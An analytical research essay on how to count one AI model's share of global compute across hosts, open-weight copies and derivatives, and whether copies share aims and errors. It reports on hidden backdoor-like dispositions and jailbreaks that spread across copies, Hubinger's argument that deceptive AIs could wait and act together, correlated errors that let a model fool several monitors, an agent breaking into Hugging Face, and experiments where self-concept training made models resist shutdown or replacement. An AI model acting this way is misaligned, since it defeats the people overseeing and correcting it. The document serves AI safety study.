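Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 include hosted inference for Anthropic but probably leave it out for OpenAI, because the two companies record revenue from partner sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* places under sales and marketing.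 On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps as revenue.

Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude on other companies' clouds, so reports of its compute spending probably cover them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models. Epoch AI follows each company's practice, which makes the two totals hard to compare. Its published median for Anthropic's compute was 68% of its median for OpenAI's. Treating hosting the same way for both companies would widen OpenAI's lead. If 10% of Anthropic's total was hosted Claude, leaving out hosting for both would lower the ratio to about 61.5%. Including it for both, at the high estimate for Microsoft, would lower the ratio to 55%.

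Anthropic defends its method by saying that it is the principal in these sales, meaning the party that sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. This is control in the accounting sense, which has little to do with operational control. Anthropic could be the principal in every sale on Bedrock and still be unable to move any of the chips that serve those customers to a training run.

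On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms so that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI any share of this revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI also gained the right to offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive. If compute belongs to whoever earns money from it, OpenAI lost its claim to as much as 0.44 million H100e, based on the 2025 estimate, even though the chips in Microsoft's data centres could go on serving the same models to the same customers.

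| Chips | Run the released model? | Earn the developer revenue directly? | Can the developer reassign them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure chips serving OpenAI models, 2025 | Yes | Yes, 20% of sales | No |
| Azure chips serving OpenAI models, after April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Bedrock chips serving Claude | Yes | Yes, all sales less Amazon's cut | Probably not |
| Chips that OpenAI rents for experiments | Mostly not | No | Yes |

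Only the first of these tests decides a model's share. The revenue test helps predict growth, since a developer that earns nothing from hosted copies has less reason to help a host run more of them. Microsoft, as a host, now has more reason to run them because it no longer passes on a fifth of the proceeds. The reassignment test measures how much compute a developer, or someone who had taken over its systems, could redirect to another purpose. That amount excludes most of the hosts' chips, even though they run the developer's model.

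### Versions, fine-tuned copies and routed conversations

On a strict reading, "one set of weights" means that every number is identical, so an updated version counts as a different model. If a model runs on 600,000 H100e and a new version replaces it over a month, each version runs on 300,000 halfway through. The largest single model's share would halve and then recover, although the developer and its hosts had used the same number of chips throughout. Cloud customers who keep the old version for another year would appear in the count as users of a separate and shrinking model.

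Even a single version may not be numerically identical everywhere. Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it run faster, and the best rounding can differ from chip to chip. It makes more sense to count the rounded copies as one model, although a strict reading would count them as different models even if no user could tell their answers apart. Copies that differ only in their instructions or in the filters around them also count as one model, since their weights are the same.

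Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model more. A bank might fine-tune a closed model on its own documents through a cloud service. One common technique leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. A layer of the model might contain a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds two thin grids, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000:

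2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the layer

The cloud company can keep one copy of the original weights in a chip's memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's request. A single group of chips might then serve a hundred fine-tuned variants in the same minute. Dividing the group's capacity among the variants would be pointless, so all of it should be counted toward the shared base model.

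The case is less clear when fine-tuning alters all the weights. A light adjustment to the tone of the answers hardly makes a new model, but months of further training might, and there is no natural dividing line between the two. A smaller model that learns by imitating a larger one's answers is a separate model, however similar its answers are, because it has its own weights and usually a different number of them.

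Some products send one conversation through several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that passed easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. Counting conversations would misstate each model's share of the compute. Suppose the router sends 80 of every 100 questions to the fast model, at one unit of compute each, and 20 to the reasoning model, at 16 units each. The fast model uses 80 units and the reasoning model 320, which is 80% of the total. Each model, including any small one that checks the conversation for abuse, should be credited with the chip time it uses.

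The models in a product can also come from different developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, according to Zinner, and all three also develop their own. If an assistant drafts a report with Claude and checks it with another company's model, the product's total compute includes both models and can't be used as the figure for either one.

### One model or a model family

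The alternative to counting a single model is to count a family, which is better defined by descent than by name. A family would then contain every model that grew out of the same initial training run, including later versions and fine-tuned variants. Developers use the word loosely for all the models they sell under one name, but they choose names for marketing. Two models with the same name may have been trained separately from the start, and a small update may get a new name.

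The narrow count covers one base model, its adapters and its copies with rounded weights. It suits risks that arise from shared weights. A thief who steals the weights file can run the same model that millions of customers use. A prompt that defeats the safeguards in one copy will probably work on most of the others, wherever they are hosted. Whether copies with the same weights also have the same aims is a separate question.

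Counting a whole model family suits arguments about growth, because a new version inherits most of its predecessor's chips, often within weeks. A version with 1% of the world's compute today could have its predecessor's 5% next month without anyone buying a chip. This is a serious objection to relying on the narrow count alone in the scarcity argument, because premise 3 concerns what a system could soon gain as well as what it has.

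Public data is too coarse for either count because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their compute by version or by family, and estimates of hosting cover everything that a cloud company serves for a developer. OpenAI's 8.2% share at the end of 2025 therefore includes small models and older versions as well as its best model. If OpenAI's most heavily used model took half of that compute, that model's share was about 4% across OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's.

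## Counting an open-weight model run by thousands of operators

Estimates of a closed model's share of compute rely on payments between its developer and a few cloud companies, but nobody holds the records needed to add up an open-weight model's share. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of more than 460 models in its Qwen series on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A company in Brazil can download one, copy it to its own machines and disconnect them from the internet, without paying Alibaba or reporting anything.

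### No way to recall the copies

The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, limit how much the customer uses or withdraw the model. Governments can also cut off access. In the summer of 2026, an export ban briefly stopped overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. A similar order could stop new downloads of a Qwen model, but it would not affect machines that already have the file. The Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, though these would presumably come too late for the models already abroad.

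Alibaba could delete its own files from Hugging Face, but many operators get their copies from someone else. Volunteers convert models into GGUF, a file format suited to ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models and that the Qwen team had published 54 of them. Even if Hugging Face removed the other 28,477, the copies on private machines would remain.

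A developer also cannot make operators install a corrected version. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many hosting companies. In the week ending 22 November 2026, its two busiest models were both versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and the one that appears to be older still processed 15.4 trillion tokens. Old models can stay in use for years. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022.

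The largest models are easier to withdraw in practice, because few people can run them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least nine H100s. Much of the public demand for such models goes to hosting companies. OpenRouter chooses among more than 80 of them, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). If someone found a dangerous defect in a large model, these companies could stop serving it within days. That could cover a large part of the compute used to run the model, but it would not be a recall, because each company would decide for itself and private copies would keep running.

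### What downloads show

In August 2026 Alibaba said that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months and that other people had built more than 300,000 derivative models from them. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since the start of the year and 151,448 derivatives. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which may explain part of the difference. On either count Qwen was far ahead of Google, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta, which had 227 million.

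Downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's file. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch a small model 50 times a day adds 50 downloads a day, while a bank that fetches a large model once and runs it on 10,000 chips adds only one.

Small models also make up most downloads. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The tiny text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which can run on a laptop, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen series.

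To produce a token, a model performs roughly two operations for each weight it uses. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so total size is not a reliable guide to compute either. The download counts below are for May 2026 and come from Lambert and Brand.

| Model | Downloads | Weights used per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 0.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
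| Qwen3-32B | 34.1 million | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | 37 billion | 74 billion |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 million | 405 billion | 810 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 million | 17 billion | 34 billion |

Qwen3-0.6B has more than four times as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1, but R1 needs about 60 times as many operations per token. The largest Qwen model in the table is twelve times the size of Qwen3-32B but needs about half as many operations per token. A copy of Qwen3-0.6B on someone's laptop adds nothing to the model's compute share, because Epoch AI counts only chips in data centres toward the world total.

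Many Qwen models also come from separate training runs, so two billion Qwen downloads are not two billion copies of one set of weights.

### What tokens show

Token counts come closer to measuring use. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Vercel's gateway, like OpenRouter, gives programmers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's traffic reached 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The newer version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 65 trillion of that week's tokens, or 31%.

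These services attract customers who compare prices and switch models easily, which probably favours cheap open-weight models. OpenRouter's figures also leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, but their share of the tokens from OpenRouter's leading open models had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Either few people still ran Llama or most of its users ran it privately, and neither the download count nor OpenRouter's figures show which.

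The private part may be very large. In November 2026 Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers who had customised their models. That is at least 280 trillion tokens a week, a third more than everything on OpenRouter. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects Fireworks's total, including models that customers have not customised, to be well above 100 trillion a day. Fireworks is one of three start-ups that Lambert uses to follow the market. Amazon and Microsoft probably host many open-weight models too, but he has not seen them publish separate figures.

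### From tokens to chips

Converting tokens into chips requires two more quantities:

chips = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ operations per second that a chip achieves

If the busiest DeepSeek model uses 20 billion weights per token, each token takes about 40 billion operations. The model processes 65 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, or 107 million a second, so it would need 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If it achieves a tenth of that during inference, the traffic would occupy about 21,500 H100e, or 0.05% of the world total, using a rough projection of 42 million H100e for the end of 2026. On the same assumptions, the customised models at Fireworks would need about 93,000 H100e, or 0.2%.

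These results could easily be several times too high or too low. Hosts store and reuse their work on text that many requests share, so much of the input takes almost no compute. But a chip that is writing long answers may achieve much less than a tenth of its peak. Even so, the public traffic of even a very popular open-weight model seems to need only a small fraction of one percent of the world's compute. If any such model has a share of several percent, most of its use must be in places where nobody publishes token counts.

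The compute left over by the largest developers gives a rough upper limit for open-weight models. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100e in operation, leaving 9.9 million for everyone else. Epoch AI lists open-weight inference as one likely use of the remainder but gives no figure for it. Smaller developers also used those chips, as did recommendation systems, video generators and biological models. So all open-weight models together probably used far less than 9.9 million H100e, and any single model used even less.

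### Five thousand operators

An invented example shows what the missing figure could hide. Suppose 5,000 operators run the same open-weight model, each on 100 H100e:

5,000 × 100 = 500,000 H100e

500,000 ÷ 16,000,000 = 3.1%

Each operator has about 0.0006% of the world's compute, too little to appear on any list of major users. Together they have nearly as much as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. The model's developer might have only 50,000 H100e of its own, so a count by developer would miss most of the chips that run the model.

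Real operators would differ in size. If ten hosting companies had 40,000 H100e each and the other 4,990 operators had about 20 each, the total would hardly change, but the ten companies would control 80% of it.

#### Why the copies might count as one

All 5,000 operators began with the same weights. An attacker can use a private copy to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, without the developer or any host seeing the failed attempts, and then use that prompt against the other copies. A disposition hidden in training would be worse. If the model wrote insecure code whenever a request mentioned a particular bank, every operator would have installed that behaviour without knowing it, and an investigator who looked at one operator's 0.0006% share would not know how far it extended.

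Operators can do little to rule out a hidden disposition in an open-weight model by examining its training material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when developers withhold their data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. It adds that concentration makes this worse, since about 200 models account for nearly half of Hugging Face's downloads. If a popular model had a hidden disposition, it could therefore spread widely before anyone noticed, though none of this is evidence that one does. Experiments are needed to establish how much copies of a model actually share.

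The other reason for adding the copies together is that no single party can switch them all off. If 90% of the operators stopped using the model after a warning, the remaining 500 would still be running it on 50,000 H100e. In the unequal version of the example, even if all ten hosting companies withdrew the model, 100,000 H100e would still be running it. The operators who ignored the warning might also be the ones with the worst reasons for keeping the model.

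#### Why they might not

The operators have different owners and give their copies different work. One copy summarises notes for a hospital while another answers a shop's customers, and neither operator can control the other's machines. The AI Wire describes a recent case in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on closed models blocked the company's staff from using them to analyse the attack code, so the staff used a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Someone else could use the same weights to write attack code, and adding the two operators' chips together would give a total that neither could use.

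The same model can give different results on the same task when different operators run it. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions, depending on which company hosted it. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero suggests a broken installation, not a copy with different views. Other studies cited in the paper found smaller differences, of up to 9% in accuracy, partly due to hardware.

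Such variation is weak evidence against a shared hidden disposition, because a host has reason to repair a copy that scores zero and loses customers, but can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed. The difference in ownership is a much stronger objection. A common defect could affect the full 3.1% of compute, but no operator controls more than 0.0006%. The larger figure would describe anybody's power only if the copies had some way of acting together.

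### Derivatives and other descendants

So far the example has assumed that all 5,000 operators run identical weights. Many real operators run descendants of a published model, and the number of descendants is uncertain. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model that its uploader had tagged with the name. According to the company's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day. Lambert and Brand apply a stricter rule, counting only models whose uploader named the parent model in a tag and excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies that merely change the file format. None of these methods can find derivatives that were never uploaded, which probably include many of the customised models at Fireworks.

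#### Fine-tuned models

Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 operators run the original weights and 2,000 run fine-tuned versions. Counting only the original weights gives 300,000 H100e, or 1.9%, and counting the fine-tuned versions as well gives 3.1%. The right count depends on what the fine-tuning has changed. If 500 operators have trained their copies to stop refusing harmful requests, a prompt that defeats refusals is irrelevant to those copies, because they already comply. But they could still write insecure code for one bank.

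The AI Wire reports that most American releases with more than 100 billion weights in 2026 started from Chinese models. An American company's model may therefore have the same defect as a Chinese one, even though customers think of the two as competitors.

#### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on answers generated by R1. It is a difficult case for counting because its weights descend from Qwen but its way of reasoning comes from R1. It had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as R1 itself. DeepSeek made a similar model by training Llama on R1's answers, and the two distilled models have no weights in common.

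A count by weights groups the first pupil with the Qwen model it started from and excludes it from R1's share. That is correct for a defect already present in the Qwen weights. But a mistaken belief that R1 expressed in its answers could have passed to both pupils, so a count of the compute affected by it would have to include all three models.

#### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of two models directly, usually two fine-tuned versions of the same base. The simplest method averages them. If the first version equals the base plus a change *A*, and the second equals the base plus a change *B*, the average is:

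merged model = base + ½*A* + ½*B*

The merged model contains all of the base model and half of each fine-tuner's changes. Merging may weaken what the two fine-tuners added, but it keeps in full any disposition of the base model that neither of them altered. The merged model should therefore count toward the base model at least as readily as either of the fine-tuned models it was made from.

Some hobbyists also build a model by stacking layers from different models, which may have no common base. Counting all of its compute toward each ancestor could make the shares of all models add up to more than 100%. Dividing the compute between the ancestors would keep the total at 100% but understate how far a defect in either one had spread.

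#### Where to stop counting

There is no natural boundary, so the practical approach is to test for the property that makes the count useful. Suppose 1,000 prompts are known to cause dangerous behaviour and 900 of them work on the original model. A descendant should be counted if 850 of the prompts work on it, but not if only 20 do. If 400 work, the decision requires judgement, and testing for a different defect might change whether the same descendant is counted.

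This test requires someone to know what to look for. Nobody does when a disposition is hidden, so descent from the published weights is the only available guide. A cautious count therefore includes every model that began from those weights, however much its owner has trained it since.

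## Whether copies of one model share aims and errors

Adding up the compute used by all copies of a model makes sense if the copies are likely to go wrong together. Identical weights are a reason to expect this but don't guarantee it, and two models with no weights in common can make the same mistakes. "The same AI" can also mean several things.

### Senses of sameness

People who study whether AIs might collude distinguish at least seven things that two instances can share.

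| What they share | Example | Bearing on compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two customers use the same version of a chatbot | Defines the narrow count of one model |
| Pretraining run, the long first stage of training | A coding model and a medical model grew out of one base | Defines the count of a model family |
| Context | Two models take turns in a conversation that both can read | Shows which instances could coordinate through text |
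| Activations | A model writes a program and then reviews it | Links the steps of one conversation, which uses very little compute |
| Memory | Several agents read and write the same notes | Helps to identify a coordinated group |
| Reward | Two instances solve parts of a problem, and training rewards both if the whole answer is right | Gives a reason to expect cooperation |
| Role in training | Some instances learned to write code and others to criticise it | Can divide one model's share into parts that behave differently |

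Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Suppose a model writes a program and the operator then asks it, in the same conversation, to check the program for security flaws. The review uses activations from the writing step, and those activations could carry a signal that isn't visible in the program itself. If the operator puts new instructions at the start of the conversation, the model must recompute everything after them, and the two steps no longer share activations.

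Shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared aims. A developer could train one model to play both sides of a game and reward each side only for its own wins. The two players would have the same weights and might read the same text, but training would have made them opponents. A developer could also reward Claude and GPT for a joint result, so that two models with different weights learned to work as a team.

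Data about chips could be used to estimate a share of compute only for instances grouped by weights or by pretraining run. Within that share, an instance's role in training can matter. Suppose the invented chatbot uses 6% of the world's compute, half of it for instances that write code and half for instances that check it. A disposition that appeared only in the writers would affect 3% of the world's compute.

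### What philosophers count as one mind

If a chatbot has anything like beliefs and desires, it is unclear what exactly has them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considered. One is the model, meaning the abstract function that its architecture and weights define, in which case all its users are talking to the same thing. Another is a physical instance, the hardware that runs the model. A third is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. The last is a thread, the conversation as a whole, even if the service switches to a different model partway through.

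Chalmers rejects the model as the individual because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. Hardware is a poor candidate too, since machines are shared and the clerk's successive messages may go to different data centres. Chalmers prefers the thread because he wants the individual to persist through the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is stronger than the thread. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If another model took over after the first few words, it would have to build its own internal state from the transcript, which contains those words but not the plan, so it might end the line differently.

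They also add two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. One treats each stretch of a conversation with a single persona as a separate mind, and the other treats all the conversations in which a model adopts the same persona as the work of one mind. There is some evidence that personas have a simple internal structure. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers had Google's Gemma 2 play 275 characters, and four directions in its internal activity accounted for 70% of the variation between them.

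The choice of what counts as one AI greatly affects compute shares. If each virtual instance is one AI, a popular model is many AIs, each with a negligible share. If the assistant persona is one AI wherever it appears, it has nearly all of the model's share. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer, partly because people ask the question for different reasons, including AI welfare and legal responsibility. An answer would not settle the scarcity argument either, because separate minds can cooperate, and a single mind spread over a million conversations might have no way to pass information between them.

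### Hubinger's argument from similar training

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs would probably all be aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want of them, or all be misaligned. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. Training the first advanced AI will take far more compute than running it. Its developer will therefore run many copies, and will fine-tune them for new jobs instead of training new models.
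2. Most other organisations will buy access to this AI, because training a rival to it would cost too much.
3. Those that do build a rival will imitate the first developer's methods, since a failed training run would be so expensive.
4. Developers will use the first AI to help build later ones, which will tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment.
5. By the time less careful organisations can afford to build such a system, the leaders will be so far ahead that it will pose little danger.
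6. Advanced AIs will therefore be aligned to about the same degree, and will cooperate easily because they are so alike.

If this is right, premise 3 of the scarcity argument is doubtful. A misaligned model with 6% of the world's compute could count on help from its copies, and perhaps from competitors' models. The many fine-tuned versions of popular models support step 1. Step 2 has held up less well, since at least five American companies and several Chinese ones train leading models. The argument now depends more on step 3, and on whether similar methods give similar results.

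#### Fine-tuning

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people should always specify what they expect to be the same across AIs. He expected AIs to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment would depend heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, what it learns from being fine-tuned for a job is mostly which job to do. If the system already had some other objective, it would keep that objective. He was unsure at what point this would become true of real systems.

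Later experiments partly support both Shah and Hubinger. Beckmann and Butlin describe how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore change much more than which task a model performs, as Shah suspected. But in other experiments, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports shifted in much the same internal direction. Different fine-tuning can produce similar misalignment, which is closer to Hubinger's picture.

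#### Conflict between similar agents

Shah also pointed out that humans are structurally very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can have conflicting goals if each system's goals refer to itself. For example, if two copies of a model each have the goal "I should keep running" and only one chip is free, they can't both achieve it.

Hubinger accepted that AIs would have some preferences of this kind, at least where they adopted them from their users. He expected AIs to be much more alike than humans, and copies to cooperate fairly well even on such matters. He considered bargaining between aligned and misaligned AIs the most dangerous kind, but did not expect both to exist at the same time. This is the weaker of his replies, because being alike may help two copies predict each other and so reach a bargain, but it doesn't remove the conflict over the chip.

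Shah also asked why misaligned AIs would all have the same wrong goal. Hubinger answered that exact copies obviously would, that fine-tuning would mostly preserve a goal, and that a misaligned AI could pass its goal on to successors it helped build. Even separate training runs might produce the same simple substitute for the goal developers intended. The reasoning is strong for exact copies but much more speculative for models from different companies.

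They also disagreed about whether people would get a warning. Hubinger thought deceptive AIs could wait until they were sure to succeed and then act together, and another participant compared them to a crew that hides its plans for a mutiny until it is strong enough. Shah expected people to discover smaller deceptions first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive out of the company's money.

#### A statistical reason for similarity

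Separately trained models may also grow more alike as they get larger. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance measures how far the predictions of separately trained models scatter around their average. Several studies of neural networks found that variance rises with size up to a point and then falls. Past that point, larger networks trained on different samples of the same data make more similar predictions. This gives step 3 some support, but the studies were about predictions, and models that make similar predictions could still have very different goals.

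### How often models make the same mistakes

Errors are easier to measure than aims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, the average pair among 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if both picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the average pair among 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

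Having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second, but accuracy mattered more. On the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues' regression implies about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other's family, agreed 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

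Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and checked their judgments against trusted labels. A correlation of 1 between two judges' errors would mean that they failed on exactly the same items, and 0 that they failed together only as often as chance predicts.

| Pairs of judges | Average error correlation |
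|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 |

GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Using a model from a different developer therefore avoided few shared mistakes. Using a much weaker model avoided more, although such a model also makes more mistakes of its own. Hossain and colleagues do not know why leading models agree so much. Adjusting for how difficult the items were for the small models left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on their main test.

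Unrelated models could give the same wrong answer because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took each of the 703 pairs among 38 models and used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. The pairs still agreed more than these estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.17 among pairs whose writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Pairs whose answers merely had similar meanings did not fail together more often than others, so two chatbots that say similar things need not share the same weaknesses.

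Different AI systems also share errors in medicine. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult patient cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of them picked the same wrong option. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, whereas 66.8% would be expected if their failures were independent. The difference is modest, and the number of cases was small.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 under one way of grading the answers and 0.21 under another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90.

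Spiro (2026) found a much higher error correlation between Claude and Gemini, 0.74, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro asked older versions of both, along with GPT-4o, to forecast 568 events. The average correlation among the three was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the events.

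#### Copies with identical weights

Even exact copies don't always fail together, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong on average. If it fails on the same 20 every time, its copies' errors have a correlation of 1. Suppose instead that it fails half the time on 40 questions and never on the other 60. Each copy still gets 20 wrong on average, but two copies fail together on only 10, where independence would give 4:

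correlation = (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

*ClinEdge* reports that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Fine-tuning can make copies differ more. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same small Qwen model, changing only the random seed, the judges' errors correlated at just 0.36 to 0.39.

### From shared errors to shared aims

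Shared errors are weak evidence of shared aims. Claude and GPT may misread the same X-ray because they learned from overlapping data, even if their aims differ. A benchmark of facts could also miss a model's aims, since a deceptive model might answer every question correctly.

Shared errors do weaken supervision, however. If an operator uses several models to check an AI's work, the number of independent judges they are worth is approximately:

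effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. A misaligned model that found a way to fool one judge would have a good chance of fooling the others, even if none of them were colluding with it.

The measurements also give some support to Hubinger's third step, since companies working separately have produced models with similar weaknesses. If similar training can produce the same weakness at several companies, it might also produce the same unwanted goal. None of these studies tested for shared goals, and their results vary widely, which is a reason for caution even about the shared weaknesses.

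### Teaching a model that its copies are itself

Copies might also cooperate because each regards the others as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when training gives a model a definite answer to what "I" refers to. They fine-tuned five versions of each of five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each version learned a different answer: that it was its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences.

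Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about identity, from which Hao and Ho had removed anything that stated or implied a desire, an intention or a value judgement. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose among fixed options. In one, another deployment existed with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. In others, a maintainer wanted to shut the model down and replace it, or to make a copy that would not improve performance. The table averages the results over the five models.

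| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

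The answers in the first column of results are the least surprising, because the weights version had learned from the dialogues that anything with the same weights was itself and was largely applying that definition. The choices about substitutes and extra copies are more informative, because nothing in the dialogues presented survival or copying as good. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences also favoured continuing themselves in a more capable successor in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the models without the added training.

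Hao and Ho induced these tendencies on purpose and measured them only in text. The models had no tools or access to their own weights and could not copy or protect anything. Each version came from a single training run on a small set of dialogues. The result for the five models without the added training is at least as important to the takeover debate. They almost never referred to an identical deployment as themselves, so having the same weights does not automatically create a sense of shared identity.

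Which systems a model regards as itself also depends on what it identifies with. A model that identifies with its weights would include every exact copy, whatever job the copy was doing. A model that identifies with its goal could include another company's model that pursued the same goal, and exclude an exact copy that pursued a different one. If this sense of identity did lead to cooperation, the cooperating group might not match any of the usual counts of a model's compute.

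### Two instances on opposite sides of a bargain

The senses of sameness can conflict, as they did in a market that Anthropic set up among its employees in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 people, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the run that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals. One agent asked $75 for a broken folding bicycle. The buyer's agent, which its client had told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, offered $55, and they settled on $65.

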